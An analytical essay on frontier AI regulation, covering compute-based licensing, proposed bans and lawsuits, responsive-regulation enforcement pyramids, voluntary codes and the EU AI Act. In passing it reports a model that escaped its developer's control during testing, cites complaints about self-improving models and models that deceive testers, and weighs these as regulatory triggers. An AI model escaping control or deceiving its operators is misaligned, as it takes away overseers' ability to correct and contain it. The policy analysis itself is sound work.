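In November 2025, Bengio told a London audience that governments should require developers to be more transparent about how they manage risk and give them incentives to take it seriously (Hersey, 2025, *Govt action on AI risks is humanity's most important project, Bengio says*). In a post that month, he suggested liability insurance for developers as one incentive, calling it "an option worth considering" (Bengio, 2025). Insurers, who would have their own money at stake, would then do part of the supervision.

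Ten months later, Bengio asked for much more. On 23 September 2026 he opened the UN Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI*). He said that frontier AI should be licensed like medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and that insurance "should be required" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). Before training a system, and again before releasing it, developers would have to satisfy independent experts that the step is safe. They would also have to monitor and report every security incident.

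In 2024, licensing was proposed as a power for governments to have ready for exceptionally capable future systems, but by 2026 it was proposed as a condition for frontier AI in general. Insurance went from a proposed option to a proposed requirement in less than a year. The speech also puts more weight on international agreement, including a common definition of an AI incident.

Bengio's address doesn't mention automatic milestones. This is weak evidence that he has given them up, since he was speaking to diplomats and had little time. Milestones matter less if every frontier developer needs a licence anyway, but they could still determine what a developer must do to get one.

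Bengio has also continued to back lighter measures. In October, he and Hinton signed a letter from more than 400 scientists asking for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems and record containment failures. According to Nichols, companies would have to report every such failure to the body, and the reports would eventually become public.

Requiring that a system be safe to train is difficult in practice because a regulator can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. The regulator needs some other fact to decide which training runs to examine.

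### Licensing by compute

Supporters of compute-based licensing argue that a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before it starts training. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, agrees that capability would be the more direct trigger. But developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained or even released it, and by then someone may already have stolen it.

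Belfield starts from four things that governments had begun to ask of developers, and describes how each could become stricter over time:

- Developers notify the government before a frontier training run. Later they would submit a safety case for the run, and eventually they might need approval to begin.
- They describe their security. Later the government would set required levels, up to protection against hostile states. In 2024 no company met the third of the five levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation.
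- They report large data centres. Later, auditors would receive anonymised usage reports and could send coded challenges to random chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with a secret training run.
- They share the results of their safety tests. Later, independent bodies would run the tests, and regulators would decide whether the company could release the model.

Under these tiered requirements, a company that refused to take part couldn't accumulate the thousands of advanced chips it needs for frontier training. For a developer, this built-in sanction is close to a ban on doing business, and the government can impose it before any harm occurs. A training run that broke the rules would have to stop, and the company might face further sanctions depending on how culpable it was.

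Others would use the same controls to stop the whole field. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* (2025) reviews ways to limit large training runs, including hardware that would let only authorised operators run a data centre above a set amount of compute.

The weakness of all these schemes is that the relationship between compute and danger changes over time. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2024 that training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times more efficient each year. At that rate, three years after a model took 10^26 operations to train, a developer could match it with about 6 × 10^24, which is below both the Californian and the European thresholds. Belfield expects governments to raise the threshold over time so that it covers only a few of the largest systems. That keeps the burden small, but a capability that needed a licence one year might not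 need one a few years later, even though it is no less dangerous.

People can also make a model more capable without training a new one. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (2026) lists three ways: using more computation when the model answers, building better software around it, and giving it access to restricted assets. Regulators who approve a model before training can't account for tools that someone adds two years later. Compute is therefore a better guide to which developers need an early look than to what they must do afterwards. To decide that, regulators need evidence about capability.

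### The case for prohibition

Some people think any graded scheme is a mistake because it lets companies approach a danger they should stay well away from. They argue that penalties work by making a harmful act more expensive or by compensating the victims. If the harm is the permanent loss of human control over AI, there may be nobody left to collect a fine or receive compensation, so neither a larger fine nor a series of rising fines would help.

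On 12 November 2026 four American nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. According to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026), they want a court order, rather than money, to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. They are suing under California's unfair competition law and for public nuisance, which means harm to public health and to people's enjoyment of their property.

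Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies don't fully understand their systems and have no reliable way to control them. It states that OpenAI took days to discover the July break-in at the outside platform. It also cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of about a 25 percent chance that AI goes "really, really badly," and Anthropic's warning, in the papers for its stock-market listing, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

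That warning poses a problem for Bengio's insurance proposal. If developers had to insure fully against the worst case, nobody might sell them a policy, and the requirement would amount to a ban. If the law capped the cover, the worst losses, which worry Bengio most, would remain uninsured.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices the plaintiffs object to. Two are recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. The other three are deploying models that pose catastrophic risks, models that hack other people's computers, and models that can escape their developers' control. No court had ruled on the claims when the suit was reported, and the executives' warnings don't establish that the companies have broken the law.

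Other suits ask for something closer to what Bengio and colleagues proposed. Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and eight states want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes both requests. The eight states' request is triggered by a capability and puts the burden of proof on the developer, much like the upper part of the ladder. After Florida's filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards.

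Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would ban superintelligence outright and pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules are in place, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Representative Ro Khanna has planned a narrower bill, which *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes as a ban on self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties. The campaigner Andrea Miotti urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot" in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026).

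Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has called for a federal AI agency since 2023, thinks the Sanders bill goes too far. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that the United States may need a pause, possibly for years, but opposes a permanent, unilateral ban. The difference between a pause and a ban matters less if the pause ends only when somebody can show that the systems are safe. A harder problem is that an American statute doesn't stop a laboratory in another country.

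A prohibition also faces the difficulty of measuring capability, since legislators have to define what they are prohibiting. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that the bill would ban. A badly placed line in a graded law might lead to an unnecessary audit, but in a criminal ban it could send people to prison for making a product that millions already use.

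But prohibitionists are right that graduated requirements have a real weakness, because the strictest ones work only if someone imposes them in time. *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* raises the objection that building if-then commitments into a treaty means racing to the brink and hoping to be able to stop there. The July incident makes this objection more serious, because the model escaped during testing, before a decision not to release it could have contained it.

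The two camps may also be closer than they appear. Bengio and colleagues hold that tests can't rule out dangerous capabilities, but that developers must still prove their plans keep risk within limits. For a very powerful model, perhaps no developer can currently provide that proof. A strict regulator would then refuse every application, and licensing would amount to a prohibition until safety research improves. The camps would still disagree about whether regulators under commercial and political pressure would really refuse.

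### Writing milestones before the danger is understood

A law triggered automatically by a dangerous capability requires legislators to describe that capability before anyone has seen it, and they may describe the wrong one. Several of the proposed bans and court orders single out recursive self-improvement, for example. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that researchers don't yet have clear frameworks even for thinking about its likely outcomes. It is hard to see how a legislature could choose the right threshold.

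A milestone can also be too vague. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a cautious person writing in 2020 that companies should pause if AI shows what looks like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. Models have since done that or come close, and the essay concludes that companies should pause. A critic could reply that the trigger was badly written, because it didn't distinguish a model that misleads a tester in a contrived experiment from one that deceives its operators at work. When a milestone is this vague, people argue about what it meant after a model has reached it, when companies have a great deal of money at stake.

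Bengio and colleagues partly avoid the problem by not relying on milestones alone. A safety case has to identify a system's hazards, including ones the legislature didn't foresee. They also want expert agencies that can act quickly, so the statute could set a broad standard and leave the tests to officials who can revise them. Zhang and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models instead requires developers to define at least one risk tier that no current model has reached and to estimate when their models will reach it.

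These remedies reduce the certainty that made automatic triggers attractive. The more freedom an agency has to decide what counts as a milestone, the less automatic the law is, and the easier it is for a company or a minister to pressure the agency. On balance, the objection is a good reason to keep detailed tests out of the statute, but a weaker reason to have no milestones. Without milestones, somebody would have to write the rules during an emergency, with no more understanding and much less time.

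### Licences and incumbents

Licensing may also protect companies that already have licences. A large developer can pay for lawyers and auditors and withstand months of delay more easily than a new one can, and it may have helped write the standards its rivals must meet. Belfield's scheme would add control over chips, so a company without a licence couldn't get the chips it needs to compete.

Belfield replies that binding requirements would exclude hardly anybody, because the cost of training already keeps most developers out. Only five to ten companies could afford frontier training in 2024, and if costs continue to rise, no start-up, university or open-source group will be able to join them. Compliance would cost these companies a small fraction of what they already spend.

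This argument is convincing for the most expensive models of a given year, but less so for dangerous capabilities, because they become cheaper over time. Bengio and colleagues reported that chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective each year, on top of the 2.5-fold annual improvement in algorithms. If both trends held, the cost of reaching a given capability would fall 3.5-fold each year, or about 43-fold in three years. A model that cost a billion dollars would then cost roughly 23 million, which a start-up could raise. The regulator would have to either require small companies to get licences, which would make the worry about incumbents much more serious, or stop requiring a licence for a capability it once considered dangerous.

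Some of the damage is avoidable. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes protecting a frontier AI regulator with cooling-off periods before officials can move between the agency and the industry, panels that include other interests, and its own technical staff. It would also scale duties so that they don't fall disproportionately on small and open-source developers. Doing without a licence doesn't guarantee an open market either, since smaller developers have the same worry about the White House's voluntary framework. A published licensing test that any applicant can meet might treat them better. But a small company with a model as dangerous as Birch's would still need safeguards as good as Birch's, and some couldn't afford them.

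## The case for combining voluntary rules with legal sanctions

Some scholars of regulation favor combining voluntary rules with legal sanctions. A regulator can use both at once, trying persuasion first and reserving penalties for companies that don't respond. Or a government can start with voluntary rules and make them binding later, once it knows which ones work.

### Persuasion with penalties behind it

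The best-known plan for combining voluntary rules with legal sanctions is responsive regulation, which Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) proposed in *Responsive Regulation*. They wanted to resolve an old dispute between people who thought companies obey the law only when they face tough sanctions and people who thought gentle persuasion works. John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, had done fieldwork on coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes, and thought each side was right about some managers. Some nursing homes took costly steps to comply in places where officials never prosecuted anyone. In other industries, executives admitted that their companies broke the law widely.

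A regulator that threatens every company insults the willing ones, which may then stop trying, but trusting them all lets the others break the rules unpunished. Chester Bowles, who worked at the American price-control office during the Second World War, concluded that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule and 5 percent would try to evade it. The other 75 percent would probably obey too, but only if the threat to the dishonest 5 percent was credible. These numbers are one official's impression, but they help explain why a regulator that hopes for cooperation still needs penalties, since few companies want to pay for compliance while a rival cheats.

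Ayres and Braithwaite arrange the regulator's options as a pyramid. In their example, the regulator first tries to persuade the company. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then it can impose a civil fine, bring a criminal prosecution, suspend the company's licence and finally revoke it. Each layer is smaller than the one below because the regulator should need it less often. When the company starts to comply, the regulator returns to milder measures.

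The book bases its case for easing sanctions once a company complies on the work of John Scholz, who modelled enforcement as a prisoner's dilemma. Both players do better by cooperating than by fighting, but each can gain by exploiting the other's goodwill. When the same players meet repeatedly, the best strategy is often tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first, retaliates as soon as the other cheats, and forgives as soon as the cheating stops. A company facing a regulator that uses this strategy loses by cheating and can always recover by complying.

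Rising penalties also make long delays unprofitable. Suppose a developer saves $1 million for every month it puts off a required security upgrade. If the only penalty is a one-time fine of $3 million, the developer gains $9 million by waiting a year. If the fine is instead $500,000 in the first month and doubles every month, the third month of delay costs $2 million and saves only $1 million, so the developer has no reason to wait that long.

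Ayres and Braithwaite draw a second pyramid for whole industries. It starts with self-regulation and moves up to "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own rules, a public authority approves them, and the state enforces them if the company doesn't. Above that are conventional government rules, first with discretionary penalties and then with automatic ones. California's SB 53 comes close to enforced self-regulation. The state can sue a large developer that breaks its own safety framework, but no official has to approve the framework first.

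### Why the top has to be believable

Companies will settle matters at the bottom of the pyramid only if they think the regulator could go higher. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore argue that the heavier the maximum sanction, the more the regulator can rely on persuasion. Their evidence is a survey of 96 Australian agencies, which found a group they call "benign big guns". These agencies had great powers but hardly ever used them. The central bank could take over other banks, for instance, and the broadcasting tribunal could close a station. The survey shows that an agency can be both powerful and gentle, but it couldn't measure whether these agencies achieved more than others did.

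A severe sanction is also useless if nobody believes the regulator will use it. If a regulator's only power is to take a television station off the air, the station knows the public won't accept that for any but the most extraordinary offence. The regulator therefore needs milder sanctions that it can use for lesser offences.

This problem could be serious for frontier AI. Once hospitals, banks and government offices depend on a developer's model, revoking the developer's licence would hurt thousands of organisations that did nothing wrong. A threat to suspend one model or to stop the developer from signing new customers would be easier to believe.

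A regulator with weak sanctions can bluff for a while. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss Keith Hawkins's finding that British water-pollution inspectors, who could count on only trivial fines, talked instead about the humiliation of appearing in court. They doubt that such a bluff would last long in a country as litigious as the United States. A frontier developer, with plenty of money for lawyers, would be well placed to challenge it.

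### A cooperative company with a dangerous model

The pyramid bases the regulator's response on how a company behaves, whereas risk tiers base duties on how much harm something could do. A regulator that used only one of them would treat four kinds of developer as follows.

| | Developer cooperates | Developer evades |
|---|---|---|
| Modest model | Pyramid: persuasion. Tiers: few duties. | Pyramid: rising penalties. Tiers: few duties. |
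| Very dangerous model | Pyramid: persuasion. Tiers: strict duties and limits on release. | Pyramid: rising penalties. Tiers: strict duties and limits on release. |

The hard case is a cooperative developer with a very dangerous model. Suppose a developer called Birch releases a model, and a month later its staff discover that anyone who rewords a question in a certain way can get expert help with a pathogen. They phone the regulator that afternoon, hand over their logs and promise a fix within three weeks.

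Birch behaved very well, so a regulator following the pyramid would stay at the bottom and agree to the plan, and the model would keep giving dangerous help for three weeks. A regulator following the tiers would take the model offline until the fix worked. But suspension is the second-heaviest sanction on the pyramid, and Birch's managers would notice that honesty had cost them three weeks of sales. Next time they might finish the fix before telling the regulator about the problem.

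In *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Ayobami (2025) supports tiered rules and, like Bengio and colleagues, would tie requirements to capability. A developer couldn't release a model at the third of four risk levels until safeguards had reduced its real-world risk to medium. If a model might reach the fourth level before its next tests, the developer would have to stop work on it until suitable safeguards were in place. These rules would apply even to developers with good records. Braithwaite's *Responsive regulation*, an online summary of the theory, describes the opposite presumption, that regulators should try the lower steps first and move up only when those fail.

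Presuming that a company will cooperate makes sense when the regulator can tolerate being wrong once. Scholz counted it as a strength of tit-for-tat that a company that always cheats can exploit the regulator only once. But when a model could help someone start an epidemic, even one such failure may do too much harm.

The conflict is easier to resolve if the regulator makes two separate decisions. It should decide whether to restrict the model by looking at how dangerous the model is, and whether to penalise the company by looking at how the company behaved. Birch would then have to take its model offline, but it would pay no fine, and the regulator would announce that Birch did nothing wrong. If the regulator can switch off only the model's answers about biology, and can check the fix within days, Birch loses even less by reporting the flaw. A company that had hidden the same flaw would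 lose its model and also face a heavy penalty, so Birch has a reason to phone the regulator.

Ayres and Braithwaite allow for this. They want some sanctions that stop a company from doing harm as well as ones that deter it, and they don't think any single pyramid suits every industry. Baldwin and Black (2007) go further in *Really Responsive Regulation*, arguing that regulators should respond to a company's attitude and also to how it works and thinks, the institutions around the regulator, how well the rules are performing, and changes in any of these. Rapid growth in a model's capabilities would be an obvious addition to that list.

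If a tiered law puts duties only on developers of dangerous models, a company with a less dangerous model might cover up an accident without breaking any rule. A law that combines the two approaches therefore needs at least one duty that applies to everyone, such as a duty not to mislead the regulator.

### Tests in competition law, nursing homes and tax

Researchers have tested responsive regulation in many industries, with mixed results. *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020) summarises a systematic review that found 30 articles, out of more than 1,000, that directly assessed how the approach performed. They covered 24 cases. Responsive regulation did better than the alternatives in eight cases and worse in six. In the other ten, it made no difference or the result depended on how officials applied it. The successes included higher tax revenue in Florida and greater energy savings by Chinese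 firms, but half of the favourable findings included no figures. These counts can't show how well the approach would work if officials applied it properly, but they do show that adopting it doesn't guarantee better results.

One of the more detailed tests concerns the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, whose chairman until 2003, Allan Fels, was known for publicising its cases aggressively. Parker and Nielsen (2011), in *The Fels Effect*, used a questionnaire sent to 2,321 of the country's largest businesses, of which 999 replied. They grouped the respondents by their opinion of the regulator. About 46 percent found it threatening and rather unfair, 35 percent fair but not very threatening, and 19 percent both tough and fair, as Ayres and Braithwaite would want.

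Businesses that didn't feel threatened reported doing less day-to-day work to comply with the law. The other two groups reported doing about the same amount as each other, but those that saw the regulator as tough and fair also felt a stronger duty to obey and were less inclined to resist or play games with the rules. The effects were modest. Opinion of the regulator alone explained about 8 percent of the variation in compliance work, and adding factors such as a company's size, resources and management raised the figure to 36 percent. The businesses were also describing themselves, and those that already meant to comply may simply have thought better of the regulator.

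Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, used the same survey to find out whether tit-for-tat happens. They asked how businesses perceived each move and counter-move in an investigation, and found little sign of tit-for-tat. Where it did occur, they found a little evidence that it improved behaviour, but none that it improved attitudes. A style closer to restorative justice, which concentrates on repairing harm and relationships, had the reverse pattern.

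One problem is that the pyramid is hard for officials to apply. *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority* (Mascini and Van Wijk, 2009) found that inspectors used different styles in comparable cases, and that businesses tended to experience their enforcement as more coercive than the inspectors intended. A company may therefore take what an official considers a mild warning as a threat.

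Australian nursing homes offer a harder test of deterrence, because researchers could compare managers' beliefs with inspectors' records. In *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai (1991) interviewed the chief executives of 410 small organisations. They asked them to imagine a home that kept failing six of the government's 31 standards, and to estimate the chance of detection, the chance of punishment after detection and the severity of that punishment. Compliance did not rise with the product of these three estimates, as it should if managers weigh costs and benefits. The perceived chance of detection had some effect, but the perceived chance and severity of punishment had none. Deterrence was no stronger among owners, profit-making homes or managers who thought more about sanctions.

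The inspectors' manner seems to have mattered more. *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (Braithwaite, 1994) compared inspection teams by their attitude to nursing homes that fell short. Compliance improved after visits from teams that believed in expressing disapproval and then welcoming the home back, and dropped after visits from teams that stigmatised offenders. Results for teams that were merely tolerant fell in between. A companion study, *Trust and Compliance* (Braithwaite, 1994), found that homes improved more when trust was present, though inspectors may also have trusted the homes that were already improving.

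Tax authorities can run experiments by sending different letters to similar taxpayers at random. Floyd, Hallsworth and colleagues, in *What motivates people to pay their taxes?*, found that messages about monitoring and enforcement changed behaviour most. In Costa Rica, Brockmeyer and Smith sent credible enforcement emails to registered firms that hadn't filed, and the share that paid rose by 3.4 percentage points. Mentioning what other businesses had reported about a firm's transactions raised compliance further. But J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials, reports in its overview *Improving tax compliance through reminder messages for taxpayers* that friendly messages generally worked better than threats in Rwanda, though small taxpayers still responded to threats.

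None of these experiments tests a full escalation from persuasion to revocation, but the nursing-home and Costa Rican results suggest that companies respond when they believe somebody will notice what they do. Frontier AI developers are harder to check. A tax office can compare a firm's return with its customers' records, but customers have no record of how well a developer tested its model for dangerous abilities. An enforcement pyramid might therefore have little effect, however severe its penalties, unless inspectors can look inside the company.

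Some features of the AI industry favour the approach. The review found that responsive regulation should work better when regulators and companies deal with each other repeatedly, and a frontier regulator would deal regularly with the same few developers. It could train a small specialist staff to be consistent, which the Dutch inspectors were not. However, the pyramid's popularity is weak evidence that it works. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, suggests that officials like it partly because it gives a theoretical justification for the professional freedom they already want.

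### Voluntary rules that became binding, and some that didn't

The second way to combine the two is to let voluntary rules become law. Liu compares an American case where this partly worked with one where it failed.

In 2013 President Obama ordered NIST to write its voluntary Cybersecurity Framework, which it published in 2014. Each federal agency already had an official responsible for security and a yearly audit by an inspector general. In 2016 the White House budget office and the Department of Homeland Security rearranged the audit questions to follow the framework's five functions, so agencies began to organise their work around it before they had to. In 2017 an executive order and a budget-office memo made the framework mandatory for federal agencies. Each agency had 90 days to report how it was applying the framework, and one that did badly risked losing part of its technology budget.

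The framework then spread through government contracts. Ohio, Iowa, Connecticut, Utah and other states also passed laws that give organisations a defence against data-breach lawsuits if their security follows an accepted standard such as this one.

The Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights also began as a voluntary code. The Obama administration published it in 2012, setting out seven rights over personal data, and said it would work with Congress to make them law. A draft bill in 2015 would have let the Federal Trade Commission enforce them. Industry called the bill a barrier to innovation, while consumer groups said it was full of loopholes and would displace stronger state laws. No member of Congress ever introduced the bill.

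According to Liu, the cybersecurity framework became mandatory only for bodies that the president already controlled through audits, budgets and contracts. The privacy code was for companies across the economy, so making it binding required a statute. Privacy was also more divisive, and two cases are too few to tell how much each difference mattered. But Liu's explanation fits the fact that the framework is still voluntary for most private infrastructure, more than ten years after NIST published it.

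Liu thinks the government could repeat this success with AI, since it buys a lot of AI and developers want its business. A contract could, for example, require a supplier to undergo the voluntary review in Executive Order 14409. But a developer could refuse the contract, and the next president could cancel the policy with a signature. The cybersecurity case is therefore better evidence that a government can bind itself than that it can bind a reluctant developer.

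In banking, a private practice did become a duty for private companies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks designed their own stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive a bad economy. Ayobami explains that after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, banks had to use scenarios supplied by the Federal Reserve, though they could still calculate the effects with their own models. An AI regulator could similarly choose the dangerous tasks on which developers must test their models and leave developers some choice of method. But Congress acted only after a disaster, and people who worry about frontier AI hope to prevent one.

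### Binding principles first, detailed rules later

Legislators could make broad duties binding from the start instead of waiting for voluntary rules to become binding. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends this for frontier AI. A principle might be that systems should be safe and secure, while a rule might specify the exact protocol for testing them. Rules give developers more certainty than principles and are cheaper for regulators to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better to new circumstances.

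The plan is to require developers to follow high-level principles, have regulators and outside experts closely monitor how they do it, and urgently build up the regulator's expertise. Rules would probably replace more of the principles over time, and some requirements could be rules from the beginning. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, obligation would be high from the start and precision would increase over time.

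For example, a law might at first require only that Birch keep its model's weights secure. Birch and its competitors try different methods, and inspectors see which ones fail. After two years, the regulator has enough evidence to require that two people approve every copy of the weights.

Schuett and colleagues base the plan on seven assumptions. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. They also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest and that regulators have little expertise or information. Finally, they assume that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that developers can cope with uncertainty. If any of these assumptions is wrong, Schuett and colleagues say, a law with more rules might be better.

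The case depends most on the assumption about regulators' judgement. An official who couldn't write a good testing protocol might still recognise a bad one, just as a restaurant inspector can spot a dirty kitchen without being a chef. But the company would know more than the official and would choose what to show them. If the regulator can't hire enough experts to see through a poor argument, a broad principle may demand less in practice than a crude rule. The assumption that developers can live with uncertainty is more likely to hold for the largest companies than for a start-up with one lawyer.

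Broad principles also fit well with responsive regulation. It seems unfair to punish a company for breaking a vague duty that it honestly misread, so a regulator would naturally begin with advice. As the rules become clearer, misreading them becomes a weaker excuse and heavier sanctions become easier to justify.

### Whether companies would write their own law

Critics of these combinations worry that industry will write the law it has to obey, as SB 53 partly allows. Ayobami points out that Meta's 2025 framework called for safeguards against a threat only if a model had every ability needed to carry it out, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic might act on partial signs. If a legislature made each framework binding, the same model could be legal for one company to release and illegal for another.

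Cooperation can also corrupt the regulator, because officials who spend years solving problems with the same few companies may come to share the companies' views. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that the conditions that encourage cooperation also encourage this kind of capture. Their remedy, "tripartism", gives citizens' groups a part in the process so that an outsider can object to a cosy deal.

For AI, this remedy is only partial. The review of responsive regulation warns that third parties notice visible, low-risk violations more easily than hidden, high-risk ones. A campaign group can see that a developer failed to publish a framework, but not that it ran its pathogen tests carelessly. Employees and auditors can see this, so protecting whistleblowers and giving auditors access are more useful than public participation. Requiring a regulator's approval would also help, especially if the regulator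 set common thresholds. The objection is therefore strong against laws that enforce whatever a company writes, but weaker against laws that require officials to approve it first.

### When a code becomes a ceiling

A code of practice can set out how companies can meet a broad legal duty, as the EU's code for general-purpose models does. But companies may do what the code describes and nothing more. The state laws on data breaches show how this could happen. An organisation that follows an accepted standard has a defence in court, so it gains little legal protection by doing better, even if it knows of a weakness that the standard does not address.

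Braithwaite responds by adding a "pyramid of supports" to the pyramid of sanctions. Regulators would encourage the best companies to take self-regulation "up through new ceilings" and then pull the others up towards the new standard. *When to Punish, When to Persuade and When to Reward* (Kolieb, 2015) develops a similar idea, a "regulatory diamond" that adds rewards for going beyond the law to penalties for falling short of it. For instance, a government might offer a developer with unusually good safeguards quicker reviews or a better chance of a contract.

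Rewards may encourage inexpensive improvements, but they seem unlikely to persuade a developer to delay a profitable model for six months when the code allows its release now. A better protection is to keep the broad duty in force even for companies that follow the code. Following the code would then be good evidence that a company had met its duty, but wouldn't excuse it from acting on a danger that it knew about and the code had missed. This gives companies less certainty, and some may see less point in signing, but that seems worth accepting for models that could cause a catastrophe.

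### Whether voluntary rules delay legislation

Once a voluntary scheme exists, politicians can say they have dealt with the problem and companies can ask for time to let it work. Liu, who supports starting with soft law, warns that treating it as permanent could lead to "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability". The privacy code gives this warning some support, because three years passed before the administration produced even a draft bill.

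But Congress can stall for reasons unrelated to voluntary rules. Senator Ed Markey introduced the AI Civil Rights Act, which would require reviews of AI systems before their use in areas such as hiring and housing, in 2024 and again in December 2025. It still hadn't received a floor vote by September 2026. Voluntary rules also don't always reduce the demand for law. Soon after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, some people in policy called on Congress to make the order's review of frontier models mandatory. It is hard to say whether the order made a statute more or less likely without knowing what legislators would otherwise have done.

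Supporters of turning voluntary rules into binding law can reduce the risk of delay by setting the date in advance. A statute could, for example, accept a voluntary code for two years and then impose binding rules unless legislators vote to stop them. Delay would then work against companies that want to avoid regulation. This approach doesn't help where legislators can't agree on any statute, which is where voluntary rules are most tempting.

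### Whether the threat of sanctions discourages disclosure

Braithwaite's fieldwork gives some support to the argument that developers will hide problems that officials can punish. Inspectors who acted like police officers learned little, while friendly ones often got tip-offs. Safety managers in coal mines would take an inspector aside, explain that head office had refused to pay for a repair, and point to the files that proved it.

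The same fieldwork also suggests that removing the sanctions would be a mistake. The safety managers talked because they wanted the inspector to force head office to act, and an inspector without that power would have been no use to them. Ayres and Braithwaite add that some people inform on others because they fear punishment themselves and expect an agency to go easier on those who help it. They would lose that reason to inform if the agency never punished anyone.

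A law can keep both advantages if it makes hiding a problem more expensive than disclosing it, which depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose the fine for a security failure is $2 million, the regulator waives it for companies that report within a week, and the penalty for hiding the failure is $40 million. A company that expects a one-in-ten chance of discovery faces an average cost of $4 million if it stays silent and nothing if it reports. But if reporting also means taking the model offline and losing $10 million in sales, silence is cheaper. The regulator would then have to raise the chance of discovery above one in four or shorten the shutdown.

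## How existing laws and bills tie duties and penalties to risk

A legislature that regulates frontier AI has to choose what triggers a developer's duties, decide what each tier requires and set the penalties. It usually leaves some of the detail to documents that companies or outside experts write. The European Union and three American states have passed such laws, and members of Congress proposed several more in 2026. Most of these laws and bills increase a developer's duties as some proxy for danger rises, but hardly any increase the fines in the same way.

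### The EU AI Act

The lower tier of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers all general-purpose models. Under a rough test in the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce text, speech, images or video. Its provider must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models in this tier are exempt from the first two duties.

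The upper tier covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act links to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, and it has to make the argument if it believes its model is an exception. The Commission can also move a model below that threshold into the tier, but then the Commission has to justify the decision with evidence such as test results or the number of users. The Commission can change the threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

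A provider in the upper tier must test its model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act describes these duties only briefly. For example, it requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity but does not define "adequate".

Most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The code's safety chapter applies only to the upper tier. A company that signs it writes a safety framework and sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before release. The company must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Incident reporting is one of the few places where the severity of an event directly changes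 what a company has to do. The first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as stolen weights, ten for a death and fifteen for serious injury.

A company that signs the code can use it to show that it meets the Act's duties, but signing doesn't give it immunity. The Commission has committed to focus on whether signatories follow the code, and it must take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must explain how it meets them, and it may receive more requests for information, according to the guidelines. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

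Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through outside experts. If it finds a problem, it can require the provider to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can first open talks with the provider and make the provider's promises binding. The Commission could use these powers much as Ayres and Braithwaite recommend, starting with talks and escalating as far as withdrawal.

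The Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For practices that the Act bans outright, such as social scoring, the maximum is 7 percent or 35 million euros. In both cases the percentage is the higher figure once turnover passes 500 million euros. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum fines are 600 million and 1.4 billion euros.

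The 3 percent limit applies to both tiers of general-purpose model, so a provider that fails to publish a summary of its training data faces the same maximum fine as one that fails to test whether its model can help make a biological weapon. The Commission can still choose a lower fine for the less serious breach. The highest fines are for uses that legislators considered unacceptable in a society that respects people's rights, and these are not necessarily the uses that could kill the most people.

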